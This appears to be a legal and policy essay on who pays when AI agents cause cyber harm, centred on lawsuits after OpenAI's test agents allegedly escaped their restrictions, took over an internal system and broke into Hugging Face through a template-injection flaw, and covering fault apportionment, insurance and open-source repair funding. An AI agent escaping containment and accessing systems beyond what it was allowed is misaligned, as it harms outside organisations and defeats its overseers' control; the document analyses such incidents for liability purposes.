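On November 16 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the same court. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed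 only 27 such incidents.

Bonta's first claim is under the Unfair Competition Law, which does not require him to show a loss. His second is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning it interferes with rights the whole community shares. California courts have applied this idea to dangerous products before. In 2017 an appeals court largely upheld a ruling that made former lead-paint makers pay to clean up old houses. Lead paint stays on the wall, but the Hugging Face attack ended in July, so Bonta has to show that the danger continues, which is why the 80 incidents matter.

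Bonta wants the court to order the two defendants, OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its operating company, to stop the alleged practices, remove the danger, return improperly obtained money, and surrender profits from the violations. He also wants each defendant to pay a penalty of $2,500 per violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. They could be far larger if the court counted each person misled by a false safety claim as a violation. The penalties would go to the government, and Hugging Face would probably get nothing.

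OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. It also pointed to its technical reports and stronger safeguards. The first argument resembles the tug owner's in *The T.J. Hooper* and is weak for the same reason, because a whole industry can be careless. But it is a fair point about enforcement, since an order against OpenAI alone would leave its competitors free to test as before. The suit was less than three weeks old in early December, and the court is unlikely to rule on who is right before 2027.

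### What section 1714.46 rules out

Both suits concern conduct that OpenAI describes as unintended. Since January 1, 2026, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code has limited how much that description can help a defendant. A company that "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed someone may not defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Under the text published in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, the company can still contest causation and foreseeability, and present evidence that someone else was at fault.

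The section creates no new right to sue. Suppose a developer's agent breaks into a clinic during a test and copies its patient records. To win a negligence claim, the clinic must still prove carelessness, causation and a recoverable loss. The developer can't avoid these questions by saying the agent acted on its own.

Developers will probably try to present the forbidden defense, that the agent decided to do it, as a permitted one, that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. A court can tell them apart by asking what the developer knew about its agents beforehand. OpenAI knew by July 5 that agents had escaped their restrictions and taken over one of its own systems, so it would have trouble calling another escape unforeseeable. A developer whose agents had never done anything similar would have had a better argument, at least before the summer of 2026.

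### Intent, knowledge and carelessness

The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is harder to use than California's law because it applies to people who *intentionally* access a computer without authorization. A victim with at least $5,000 in losses over a year can often sue, and the cost of investigating the attack counts toward that sum.

Hugging Face could argue that OpenAI intended hacking, since it had told its agents to hack. OpenAI would answer that its staff intended them to attack only practice targets, which is probably a good enough answer under a statute written for human intruders. The agents pursued access on purpose, and some of their recorded reasoning described the plan as hacking. But to count that against OpenAI, a court would have to treat a program's reasoning as the company's own intent, and no settled rule allows it to do so.

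Hugging Face's chief executive said there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. That does not rule out intentional access, because a person can deliberately access a computer out of curiosity, without malice.

| Claim | What the victim must prove about the developer's state of mind | How well OpenAI's account supports it |
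| --- | --- | --- |
| Federal hacking statute | It intended the unauthorized access | Poorly |
| California's computer-crime law | It knew of the access, or perhaps deliberately avoided knowing | Somewhat better |
| Negligence | Nothing, if it failed to take reasonable care | Well |

Willful blindness usually means suspecting the truth and taking steps to avoid confirming it. The June 27 decision to let the test continue looks more like poor judgment. The staff knew that agents were misbehaving inside OpenAI's network, but they didn't know that the agents would attack Hugging Face two weeks later. A developer that ran the same test in the same way in 2027 would find it much harder to deny knowing the risk.

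The negligence claim is far stronger. Suppose, using invented figures, that pausing the tests for two more weeks after July 5 would have cost OpenAI $2 million and prevented another escape, and that such an escape would do $20 million of harm to outsiders. Under the Hand formula, OpenAI should have paused if the chance of another escape was above 10%, which is a low threshold for agents that had already escaped once.

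OpenAI's best defense is that it closed the flaws it had found and reported the latest one to the program's maker within a day, and that the agents then escaped through a flaw nobody knew about. But OpenAI only needed to foresee that agents trained to find flaws might find another. It also concludes in its report that the guardrails in its public products would have detected the attack as unsafe. Running them to alert staff without blocking anything would have taken few resources and would not have spoiled the test.

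Negligence is the easiest claim for Hugging Face to prove, but it may also be the least likely to result in compensation. The company's main losses were probably the costs of investigating the attack and rebuilding its systems, and the economic loss rule could bar a negligence claim for those costs. The two hacking statutes cover them but require proof of intent or knowledge.

### Should the developer pay even if it was careful?

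Hawthorne's *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* questions whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk that agents will harm outsiders. Under negligence, a developer that took reasonable care doesn't have to pay when its agents escape and cause harm, so the victim bears the loss.

The case for strict liability is stronger here than when customers misuse a model, because a developer testing its own agents is using a dangerous thing, not just selling it. The developer also decides how many tests to run, and strict liability would give it a reason to skip those not worth the risk. Ramakrishnan objects that developers would withdraw abilities that benefit the public. This objection is weaker when nobody outside the company is using the model, but it still has some force because these tests help developers design safeguards for the public.

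The law could also treat agents like employees. An employer generally pays for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it supervised them carefully. OpenAI's agents were trying to complete the task it had given them, so the comparison is quite close. But a program, unlike an employee, cannot be legally at fault, so a court would have to extend the rule or a legislature would have to write a new one.

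### The response in Washington

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee on September 15 that AI companies should not be exempt from liability. He argued that the best way to guarantee safety is to make those who create the technology "liable for what they build and generate."

On September 30, several senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. They argued that liability would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents. Civil liability could do this without a finding of intent. Criminal liability is harder to justify when nobody meant to cause harm, unless a company knowingly ignored the danger.

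The most relevant proposal is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). That would fill the gap the hacking statutes leave in cases like Hugging Face's. Even if it passed, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

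However, liability could make developers more secretive. LASST took many of its facts from OpenAI's own technical report, so a developer that published less might have been harder to sue. Bonta alleges that OpenAI disclosed only a third of its incidents, which suggests that voluntary disclosure is already incomplete. The best remedy is to require developers to report every escape and to penalize hidden escapes more heavily than reported ones.

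### Should Hugging Face's own flaws reduce its compensation?

The agents got in through two flaws in how Hugging Face processed datasets uploaded by users. One was a template injection, a known class of flaw in which a program treats an outsider's text as instructions, as in SQL injection. Hugging Face was responsible for fixing the faulty code. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, the state's general negligence rule makes people responsible for their carelessness except to the extent that the victim's own carelessness contributed to the injury. OpenAI could therefore ask a court to reduce any damages for negligence.

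The flaw's membership in a known class doesn't show that Hugging Face was careless. OpenAI would have to prove that a reasonable company would have found and fixed the flaw in time. If an ordinary scan would have missed it, Hugging Face should recover its full losses. If Hugging Face's own scan had listed the flaw months earlier and nobody had acted, it would be fair to reduce that amount.

Even then, the reduction should usually be small. Suppose repairing the flaw costs $20,000, a break-in costs $5 million, and the chance that criminals will use the flaw is 5% a year. The company already expects to lose $250,000 a year to criminals, and it can rarely recover anything from them. A 0.1% chance that a developer's agents will break in adds only $5,000 to that expected loss. Full compensation for the added risk would give the company little reason to leave the flaw in place.

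A large reduction in damages would weaken the developer's incentives more than a small one. Most organizations have an old flaw somewhere, so if courts halved the damages whenever agents exploited one, developers would ignore about half the harm their agents cause when they escape.

The developer has a stronger argument about losses that the victim's carelessness made worse. If agents get from a company's website into its other databases because the company left passwords unencrypted, as Equifax did, the company should bear a larger share of the loss from those databases than of the loss from the website. But if the company proves that the developer knowingly broke in, the company's carelessness should rarely matter. Courts have traditionally refused to reduce what an intentional wrongdoer owes because the victim was careless.

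## How one loss is divided among several parties

A court that reduced Hugging Face's damages because the company had written its code carelessly would be applying comparative fault. Under this rule, a judge or jury assigns a percentage of the blame to everyone who contributed to a loss, and a victim with 20% of the blame recovers at most 80% of the loss. A court can also use these percentages to divide a loss among a careless operator, vendor and AI developer.

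If a defendant can't pay, the amount the victims receive depends on the liability rule. Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own percentage. Under joint and several liability, the victims can collect the whole amount from any liable defendant, even one with a small percentage. A defendant that pays more than its share can usually seek contribution, which is repayment from the others for their shares.

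American states use different rules. Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer's *Joint and Several Liability and Contribution Laws in All 50 States*, a law firm's survey updated in June 2026, counts seven states with full joint and several liability and 14 with several liability only. The other 29 mix the two, often by making a defendant liable for the whole loss only if its share of the blame reaches a set level.

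The best-known defense of joint and several liability is *American Motorcycle Assn. v. Superior Court* (1978). A teenager lost the use of his legs in a motorcycle race for novices and sued the organizers. One of them argued that, since juries could now measure fault, each defendant should pay only its percentage. The Supreme Court of California disagreed, reasoning that a defendant whose carelessness helped cause the whole injury is a cause of all of it, even if others were careless too. The court did let the organizer seek partial repayment from the boy's parents, who had allowed him to race.

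### A $10 million breach

Suppose thieves use an SQL injection flaw to copy a hospital group's records and cause $10 million of harm to its patients, who are not at fault. A jury gives 50% of the blame to the operator, which ignored a patch for months, and 30% to the vendor, which never scanned its code. It gives 10% to the AI developer, which ignored a warning about the thieves' account, and 10% to the attacker, whom nobody can find. Assume that the economic loss rule doesn't block the patients' claims.

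Under several liability, the operator owes $5 million, the vendor $3 million and the AI developer $1 million, so the patients receive $9 million. If the operator is bankrupt, the patients receive $4 million.

Under joint and several liability, the patients can collect the full $10 million. If the operator is bankrupt and the attacker is missing, the vendor and the AI developer have to cover all of it, and they may disagree about how to split it. A California court settled such a dispute in *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman* (1983). A jury had awarded $1.5 million and put 10% of the blame on a hospital, 40% on one doctor and 50% on another, who then filed for bankruptcy. The first doctor wanted to split the bankrupt doctor's half equally with the hospital. The court divided it one to four, in proportion to their fault, so the hospital owed $300,000 in total and the doctor owed $1.2 million.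 By the same method, the vendor and the AI developer split the $10 million three to one and pay $7.5 million and $2.5 million.

The AI developer then pays a quarter of the loss for a tenth of the blame, and it can owe even more. LexPlug's *Gehres v. City of Phoenix* describes an Arizona case in which defendants with 2% and 3% of the blame had to pay the entire judgment because the party with the other 95% was insolvent. The court thought it better for a wrongdoer to pay too much than for an innocent victim to go unpaid. Arizona has since moved to several liability. The court's reasoning is still persuasive for the patients, who are blameless, but it would make a wealthy AI developer a defendant in almost every large breach.

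Contribution doesn't always correct an unfair division. According to Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer, Alabama generally doesn't allow contribution between wrongdoers without an agreement. If the patients there collected the whole $10 million from the AI developer, the developer would usually have to bear all of it, even if the vendor and the operator could easily pay.

Settlements can also shift the loss. Texas's *Civil Practice and Remedies Code* bars anyone from seeking contribution from a party that has settled. Suppose the loss is $10 million, a jury assigns 60% of the blame to the operator, 30% to the vendor and 10% to the AI developer, and the vendor has already settled for $500,000. Because the operator's share is above the state's 50% threshold, the patients can collect the remaining $9.5 million from it. The operator can recover $1 million from the AI developer but nothing from the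 vendor, so it ends up paying $8.5 million, which is $2.5 million more than its share of the blame.

An operator that sues for its own losses faces stricter rules than the patients do. In Texas, it recovers nothing if it bears more than half the blame. In four other states and the District of Columbia, bearing even 1% of the blame is enough to defeat a negligence claim, according to Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer's *Contributory Negligence Comparative Fault Laws Chart*. An operator in one of those places could recover nothing from a far more careless vendor because it installed a patch a little too late.

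### Blaming a thief whom nobody can find

A jury might reasonably assign the attacker more than 10% of the blame. If it assigns 80%, the other three parties share the remaining 20%, and under several liability the patients recover only $2 million. Each percentage point assigned to the missing attacker costs the patients $100,000.

In 1998 a dissenting judge in Connecticut predicted that juries comparing a criminal with a careless, insured defendant would put nearly all of the blame on the criminal, according to the opinion reproduced on the case-law site Hall Approved. The state's legislature ruled out such comparisons the next year. Victims have fared better in Georgia, where courts let juries compare a criminal with a careless property owner. HPY Law's *Apportionment Verdicts* (2017) reports that juries there repeatedly assigned the owners large percentages of the blame. But jurors may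 be less strict with a company that failed to stop a hacker on another continent than with a motel that failed to light its parking lot.

Georgia's supreme court has held that juries must give an absent criminal some of the blame if the evidence compels it, according to BCLP's *Georgia Supreme Court Takes Aim at Premises Liability and Apportionment*. New Jersey's highest court also decided, in *Blazovic v. Andrich* (1991), that juries should compare the fault of careless defendants with that of people who did harm on purpose. Florida's highest court refused to allow this comparison in 1997, calling it "irrational" to let a business pay less because of the crime its security should have prevented (quoted in Florida District Courts of Appeal, 2009). Florida has since changed its law for suits against property owners.

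Texas lets a defendant blame someone it can't identify. If the defendant shows a reasonable probability that an unknown person committed a crime that helped cause the loss, the jury can consider that person's share of the blame under the name "John Doe" or "Jane Doe". Even a small share for Doe can greatly reduce what a defendant owes. In the $10 million example, the operator has exactly 50% of the blame, so it owes $5 million. If the jury couldn't consider the attacker and kept the other shares in the same ratio, the operator would have about 56%, which is above the 50% threshold, and would be liable for the full $10 million.

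Under a compromise in the Restatement (Third) of Torts, the jury can assign part of the blame to the criminal, but a defendant that failed to protect the victim from that specific crime is liable for the criminal's share as well as its own. Claimants asked Indiana's supreme court to adopt this rule in a case reported by Indiana Courts (2013). The table shows what the patients would receive if the rule applied to all three companies and their shares of blame stayed in the ratio of five to three to one.

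| Rule | Attacker 10%, all three solvent | Attacker 10%, operator bankrupt | Attacker 80%, all three solvent | Attacker 80%, operator bankrupt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Several liability | $9 million | $4 million | $2 million | $0.9 million |
| Several liability with the Restatement rule | $10 million | $5 million | $10 million | $8.9 million |
| Joint and several liability | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |

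The Restatement rule suits known classes of flaw because the risk of crime is the main reason to remove them. The EU's rule on third-party acts goes further in the same direction. Oddly, if the operator is bankrupt, the patients get more under the Restatement rule when the jury puts most of the blame on the thief, because the other defendants have to cover the thief's share but not the operator's. It is also less clear that an AI developer has a duty to protect a particular hospital's patients from theft.

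### When nobody knows which model the attacker used

The AI developer pays its share only if the patients can show whose model the thief used. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that harms from AI are hard to trace to particular design choices. The victim of a hack may not even be able to identify the model, because the server's logs may show what the attacker did but not which model wrote the commands. The Texas procedure for unknown people covers only criminals, so it wouldn't let the jury consider an unidentified AI developer's share.

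California's courts have dealt with a similar problem twice. In a 1948 case, two hunters had fired carelessly in the same direction, and nobody could tell whose shot had hit a third man in the eye. The state's supreme court required each hunter to prove that the shot wasn't his, and since neither could, each was liable for the full loss.

The later case was *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell developed a tumor that she blamed on DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy to prevent a miscarriage. About 200 companies had made DES from the same formula, and Sindell couldn't find out which one had made her mother's. The court let her sue the makers of a substantial share of the DES on the market. Each would pay a percentage of her damages equal to its market share unless it proved it couldn't have made the drug her mother took. Over many cases, each company would pay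 for roughly the harm its own product had done. The dissenting judges objected that a company with a small share probably had nothing to do with Sindell's illness.

Market-share liability works much less well for AI models, because they aren't identical. Suppose three supervised services have 60%, 30% and 10% of the market. The largest checks its users' identities and the smallest doesn't, so criminals use the smallest for 70% of their break-ins. If the three had to divide the AI developer's $1 million by market share, the service that checks identities would pay $600,000 and the one criminals use most would pay $100,000.

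A court could excuse the careful company, but then the patients would get little. The Supreme Court of California held in 1985 that a maker of the drug DES with 10% of the market didn't have a substantial share, so the patients couldn't sue the smallest service alone. It held in 1988 that each maker owes only its market share of the damages, so the patients would recover $400,000 by suing the two smaller services together. Dividing the bill according to each company's share of known attacks would be more accurate, but the company that looked hardest for criminals would pay the most because it would find the most attacks.

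*Sindell* fits better if several companies host the same open-weight model without checks, because their products are alike. It doesn't help when a thief runs the model at home, because nobody knows how many copies people have downloaded.

For supervised services, a duty to keep and search logs would be more useful. The DES makers had no records of who took the drug, but an AI service may have a prompt that names the hospital's server. If the patients can narrow the list to two careless services and one has deleted its logs, a court could make that company prove the thief used something else, as it did with the hunters. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) suggests a presumption of defect, much like those in EU product law, for cases where an AI system causes a foreseeable kind of harm.

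### Contracts that move the loss again

The companies may have agreed in advance to divide the loss differently, through an indemnity clause in which one promises to cover another's liability. Contribution divides a loss according to fault, but indemnity can shift all of it to one party. Under Texas law, such agreements take priority over the percentages of fault the jury assigns.

Suppose several liability applies and the vendor's licence requires the operator to cover any claims by patients. The operator then pays the vendor's $3 million as well as its own $5 million. If the operator is a large hospital group, it might instead get the vendor to cover up to $2 million of its liability, in which case the operator pays $3 million and the vendor $5 million. The patients didn't agree to either clause, so they can still sue both companies. If the operator goes bankrupt after promising to cover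 the vendor's share, the vendor will recover little of that money.

A business without a written promise of repayment may recover nothing. Zoll, a medical company, bought email services from Fusion, which relied on technology from Barracuda. A 2018 breach at Barracuda exposed the health information of Zoll's patients and led to a class action against Zoll. An insurer that had taken over Zoll's and Fusion's claims tried to recover the costs from Barracuda. In November 2025, the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a judgment for Barracuda. Pierce Atwood's *First Circuit Rejects Post-Data Breach Indemnification Claims Against Technology Vendor* explains that the insurer couldn't establish a right to repayment under the contracts or general principles of fairness. A hospital should therefore find out which companies its supplier relies on and ask for a promise that covers their failures.

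An AI developer could also require its users to promise to cover any losses they cause, but that promise is worthless if the user is a thief. A similar promise from a company that resells access to the model is worth more, and it gives the reseller a reason to check its customers.

### Fault, prevention or benefit

Nobody can check the percentages used to divide a loss by fault, though the method seems fair. In the $10 million example, raising the attacker's share from 10% to 80% cut the patients' recovery from $9 million to $2 million, and no measurement could show which percentage was right.

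An experiment with mock jurors suggests that users and victims can also end up with blame that people first assigned to an AI system. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, asked 199 people online to divide the blame for accidents involving AI. About 36% gave some to the AI system itself, which can't pay anyone. The researchers then told everyone that the system couldn't legally be at fault and asked them to divide the blame again. In 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI system, some of its share went to the user or the victim instead of the company that ran it. One participant raised the victim's share from 10% to 25% and cut the company's from 40% to 30%. The participants didn't deliberate as a jury would, and none of the accidents was a hack, but blame could shift in the same way when an AI agent breaks into a system by itself.

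Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for companies and users that are careless with generative AI. This would help when a user can't pay, though not when jurors blame the victim. The experiment found little sign that jurors who know the rule would invent some fault by a rich defendant, which is one worry about this approach. Ten of 258 answers crossed a legal threshold after participants learned about it, compared with three of 131 in the control group.

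*Where Intention Goes* would divide responsibility by how much each party's intentions shaped the harmful output. This makes sense when a chatbot harms its own user. In a hack, it would assign most of the responsibility to the attacker, who asked for the break-in, so the patients would need joint and several liability to recover much.

Dividing the loss by cost of prevention would put most of it on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented it for the least money. The best objection is that the answer depends on which costs the court counts. With hindsight, the AI developer could have stopped this theft by spending $100 to investigate one account, far less than the $20,000 it might cost the operator to install the patch. But if the developer's system flags 50,000 accounts a year, investigating all of them costs $5 million. A court has to compare the costs of whole policies,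 because nobody knows beforehand which account or line of code will matter. If it does, the cost of prevention is the best guide to how much blame each company deserves.

Dividing by benefit would make the businesses that profit from risky technology pay for the harm it does. In *Sindell*, the court gave a related reason for making drug companies pay: a manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost among its customers. But the result depends on how the court measures benefit. Suppose the operator earns $600,000 a year from the service that was hacked, the vendor earns $30,000 from the licence, and the AI developer earned $50 from the thief. The operator would pay about $9.5 million of the loss and the AI developer about $800. If the court used each company's total revenue instead, the AI developer might pay nearly everything. Under either measure, a vendor that scans its code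 every week would owe as much as a vendor with the same income that has never scanned.

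## Insurance, funds and who pays for repairs

However a court divides a loss, victims can collect only from parties that have the money, and many small vendors and open-source volunteers don't.

### Vendors that cannot pay

Lawyers call a party judgment-proof if it can't pay everything a court says it owes. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, works out how this affects the care it takes. The law would like every party to minimize x + p(x) × L, its spending on care plus the expected loss. A party with assets of only y instead minimizes

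x + p(x) × min(y, L)

because it can't lose more than y.

Suppose a small vendor has $2 million in assets, and its program has a 10% chance of causing $200 million of harm this year. The expected harm is $20 million, but the vendor can't lose more than its assets, so its own expected loss is only $200,000. For $150,000 it could scan and repair its code and halve the risk, which would prevent $10 million of expected harm. Under strict liability, this would save the vendor only $100,000, so it won't do it. Under negligence, a vendor that takes this care owes nothing, so the same work would save it $200,000 and be worth doing. Negligence therefore gives poor vendors a stronger incentive than strict liability, though a vendor with only $1 million would skip the work under either rule.

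Such a vendor also has little reason to buy liability insurance, because most of the premium would cover losses it could not pay itself. Full coverage would cost this vendor about $20 million a year, ten times what it owns.

A legislature could require partial insurance. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) gives the example of a person with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm, and so expects to pay $1,000. If the law requires $500,000 of cover, the premium is $5,000, which is much closer to the expected harm of $10,000. Insurance may make people more careless, because someone else pays for their accidents, unless the insurer can see how careful they are and charge careful customers less. AI scanning should help insurers judge this, since they could scan a vendor's code before setting the premium.

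Compulsory insurance can also shut out people whose work does more good than harm but who can't afford the premium. Open-source volunteers are an example, because nearly all the benefit of their work goes to other people. Requiring insurance makes sense for companies that sell software, but many volunteers would stop publishing if they had to buy it.

Large vendors can be judgment-proof too. A vendor with $5 billion in assets could pay for 2,500 breaches at $2 million each, but if all 10,000 of its customers were breached in the same week, it could pay only a quarter of the total cost.

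### How the operator's insurance works

An operator's cyber insurance typically pays for investigating a breach, restoring systems, lost income and claims by people whose data leaked, up to a limit. The insurer can then try to recover the money through subrogation, which means taking over the operator's right to sue whoever caused the loss.

An insurer that pays an operator's claim gets no better rights against the vendor than the operator had. If it pays a clinic $250,000 and the vendor's licence caps liability at $5,000, it can normally recover no more than $5,000 under the contract. The insurer that sued Barracuda over the breach affecting Zoll's patients recovered nothing. When an insurer can't recover from the vendor, it has to cover the cost through premiums, so careful operators end up paying for vendors' mistakes. Insurers can judge which programs are risky better than a single clinic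 can, and they could put some pressure on vendors by charging more to operators that use the risky ones.

Insurance often covers only part of the loss. *Cyber Losses Run Up To 140 Times The Top Insurance Claims* (Hinton, 2026) describes a study of 69,683 claims. Half of the claims from large companies exceeded about $283,000, and the top 2.5% exceeded $22 million. Cyberwrite, which sells risk models to insurers, compared these figures with 26 documented attacks and found losses of up to 140 times the top claims. Cyberwrite has an interest in larger policies, and 26 major attacks are weak evidence about ordinary ones, but several of the small firms in its sample closed permanently.

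### Patch deadlines and AI exclusions

Some insurers pay less when an operator has ignored a patch. Westchester (2021), part of the insurer Chubb, introduced a term that gives full cover for 45 days and then reduces it if the software is still unpatched. Chubb says it may add this term for customers with weak patching practices.

Other insurers are stricter. Coalition's *Taking Responsibility in the Age of Non-Stop CVEs*, published in July 2025, describes a policy whose cover falls from 100% to zero the longer a patch has been available. Another policy excludes losses from any flaw with a severity score above 8 out of 10 if the operator hasn't patched it within three weeks. Coalition competes with the insurers that use these exclusions and doesn't use them itself, but its figures are a good argument against the three-week rule. About 61,764 recorded vulnerabilities were severe enough to trigger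 the rule, and around 60% of Coalition's customers had at least one of them. Attackers were known to have used only 732. A rule limited to those 732 would direct operators to the patches that matter most.

Many operators would struggle to meet any of these deadlines. The median company rated by Moody's takes 87 days to fix half of its vulnerabilities that attackers are known to be using (Hinton, 2026, *PHP2Shell Claims Haven't Arrived. Coalition Says That's The Calm Before The Storm*). More than half of these flaws would still be open at such a company on day 45. Some of the delay is deliberate. *Half Of Security Leaders Knowingly Leave Critical Flaws Open* (Hinton, 2026) describes a survey in which 54% of 1,300 security leaders said their organizations at least sometimes knowingly left serious flaws unpatched. The survey's sponsor sells software with fewer flaws.

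Since attackers may need only a day to exploit a patched flaw, 45 days of full cover gives operators little reason to patch quickly. Reducing the cover after the deadline can hurt patients, because an operator that loses its insurance may be unable to compensate them. Insurers would do better to reward fast patching through the price. Coalition, for example, lowers the deductible for customers that go a year without a claim and take steps such as fixing critical flaws within 30 days of a warning.

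Insurers have also started to exclude losses caused by AI. In January 2026 ISO, which drafts standard policies for US insurers, introduced an optional exclusion for generative AI in general liability policies, according to the law firm Fenwick. A study by the research organization RAND found that some insurers exclude AI losses, some expressly cover them, and most don't mention them, which makes disputes more likely (Hinton 2026, *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*). RAND had no data on how many insurers had adopted ISO's exclusion.

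These exclusions matter less to a hacked clinic than to an AI developer sued over a customer's attack. Airmic, an association of risk managers, says that insurers don't typically exclude AI itself and that terms on known vulnerabilities may matter more after Mythos. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* warns that insurers are regulating AI by refusing to cover it. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, expect the lack of coverage to be temporary, since cyber insurance also began with a few small policies and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States.

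### When every customer claims at once

Insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 clinics, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $2 million breach. It expects 100 breaches and $200 million in claims. If the breaches are independent, it will very rarely see more than 130, so $260 million will nearly always cover the claims.

Now suppose all the clinics run the same program, and each year there is a 1% chance that one flaw lets attackers into all of them. The insurer still pays an average of $200 million a year, but it owes nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $20 billion in the other.

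In October 2026 insurers had a scare of this kind over two flaws in PHP, a programming language behind roughly 70% of websites whose server-side language is known. The flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, let attackers run code on a server without logging in, and attackers were trying to use them four days before the patches came out. Hinton reports that by early November there had been millions of attempts but few insurance claims. Coalition's chief underwriter expected claims to follow weeks later. Old websites run many versions of PHP, and an exploit built for one often fails on another. That variety protects insurers from a single enormous loss, though less so if AI makes it easy to adapt an exploit to each version.

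*PHP2Shell shutdowns test cyber policy triggers* (Cueto, 2026) reports that the first losses came mostly from companies that shut down their own systems as a precaution. If a policy covers lost income only after an attack, a clinic that sensibly takes its server offline for a night has to bear the loss itself. Insurers should cover short precautionary shutdowns, since a night's lost bookings cost much less than a breach.

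Insurers can limit what they pay for widespread events. Westchester's 2021 terms allow separate limits and deductibles for attacks that also affect organizations with no connection to the customer, much as property insurers treat floods and earthquakes. Chubb (2021) gives NotPetya as an example of such an attack. A clinic might have $2 million of cover for an ordinary breach but only $500,000 if the flaw is in a program that thousands of others use. The lower limit helps keep the insurer solvent by leaving much of the loss with the clinic, which had no control over the program's code.

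The alternative is a government backstop, in which taxpayers cover part of the insured losses above some level. Swiss Re, which insures insurers, argues that extreme cyber losses are by definition too large for the private sector (Hinton, 2026, *Swiss Re*). Swiss Re would benefit if governments took on the worst losses, but its argument has some merit, because an insurer that collects $200 million a year can't easily keep $20 billion in reserve. Congress created a backstop for terrorism in 2002, and the Biden administration's 2023 cybersecurity strategy proposed exploring one for cyberattacks.

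The main objection is that a free backstop would subsidize insecure software. Suppose the government promises to pay 80% of losses above $5 billion. It would pay $12 billion in the $20 billion disaster, so if that disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, the promise is worth $120 million a year. If insurers get it free, they can cut each clinic's premium by $12,000 a year, and clinics have less reason to avoid the risky program. The government should charge for its promise and take over the right to sue a careless vendor. That right would be worth little if the vendor's licence still capped its liability at a year's fee.

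A backstop for known classes of flaw should come with duties for vendors. Unlike building owners, who can do little to prevent terrorism, vendors can prevent SQL injection cheaply.

### Vendors that promise to pay

Some security companies offer to pay customers who get hacked while using their products. *Lemons and Liability*, a conference talk by Woods, lists 14 companies offering such warranties by early 2023, with limits from $50,000 to $5 million.

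A warranty could help buyers who can't tell safe code from unsafe. If a careless vendor's customers each have a 1% yearly chance of a breach, the vendor would pay an average of $10,000 a year per customer on a $1 million warranty, while a careful vendor whose customers have a 0.1% chance would pay $1,000. Buyers can treat the warranty as evidence of quality because careless vendors can't afford to match it.

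But this works only if the warranty pays. If its conditions rule out 95% of claims, it costs the careless vendor $500 and the careful one $50, so both can easily offer it. Woods found that the conditions are often strict. One warranty's $5 million limit fell to $250,000 for customers with 500 terabytes of data or less, and some companies paid at most $1,000 per machine. One testing company covered only vulnerabilities already on record when it did its audit.

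There is little evidence on whether warranties pay out. Woods reports that customers gave higher ratings to protection software sold with a warranty (4.81 against 4.46), but gives no figures for claims or payments. The ratings may show that good companies offer warranties, or just that buyers find warranties reassuring. These warranties also cover security products, whereas a clinic needs one from the company that wrote its booking program.

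### The bill for repairs

Insurance and warranties pay for damage. Somebody also has to pay for repairing the code, and for open-source software this is often nobody's job.

Anthropic has made the following commitments, described in its *Project Glasswing* (2026) and *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

| Commitment in 2026 | Value | Form |
| --- | --- | --- |
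| Project Glasswing, April | Up to $100 million | Credits for using its models |
| Donations to open-source organizations, April | $4 million | Cash |
| Defender Advantage Fund, August | $35 million | Credits for groups that help secure open-source software |

About 97% of this is in credits. Maintainers can use credits to find flaws, test them and draft patches, but not to pay their rent. The credits probably cost Anthropic less than their face value. Some of the Glasswing credits also go to companies such as Amazon and Google, which can afford their own security work.

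Repairs mostly need more people to do them. By November 2, Glasswing had produced 37,966 findings, of which 7,349 had reached Anthropic's public register. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, counted 5,276 of these as real and unique, and 217 as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added 4,613 findings to the register but only 15 fixes.

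By a rough estimate, the $4 million donated in cash would cover at most a quarter of the cost of checking and repairs. Checking the 30,617 findings that hadn't reached the register, at two hours each and $100 to $250 an hour, would cost $6 million to $15 million. Repairing the 5,059 confirmed flaws at $2,000 each would cost another $10 million. The total of $16 million to $25 million leaves out repairs to any real flaws among the unchecked findings.

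Anthropic can fairly reply that it didn't put these flaws in the code, and that maintainers would rather hear about them from Anthropic than from an attacker. It has also paid for some of the checking, and in October it launched a free scanner that projects can opt into, according to Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). But it has sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked to receive everything. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, examined 34 of the 45 reports the project received and found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities.

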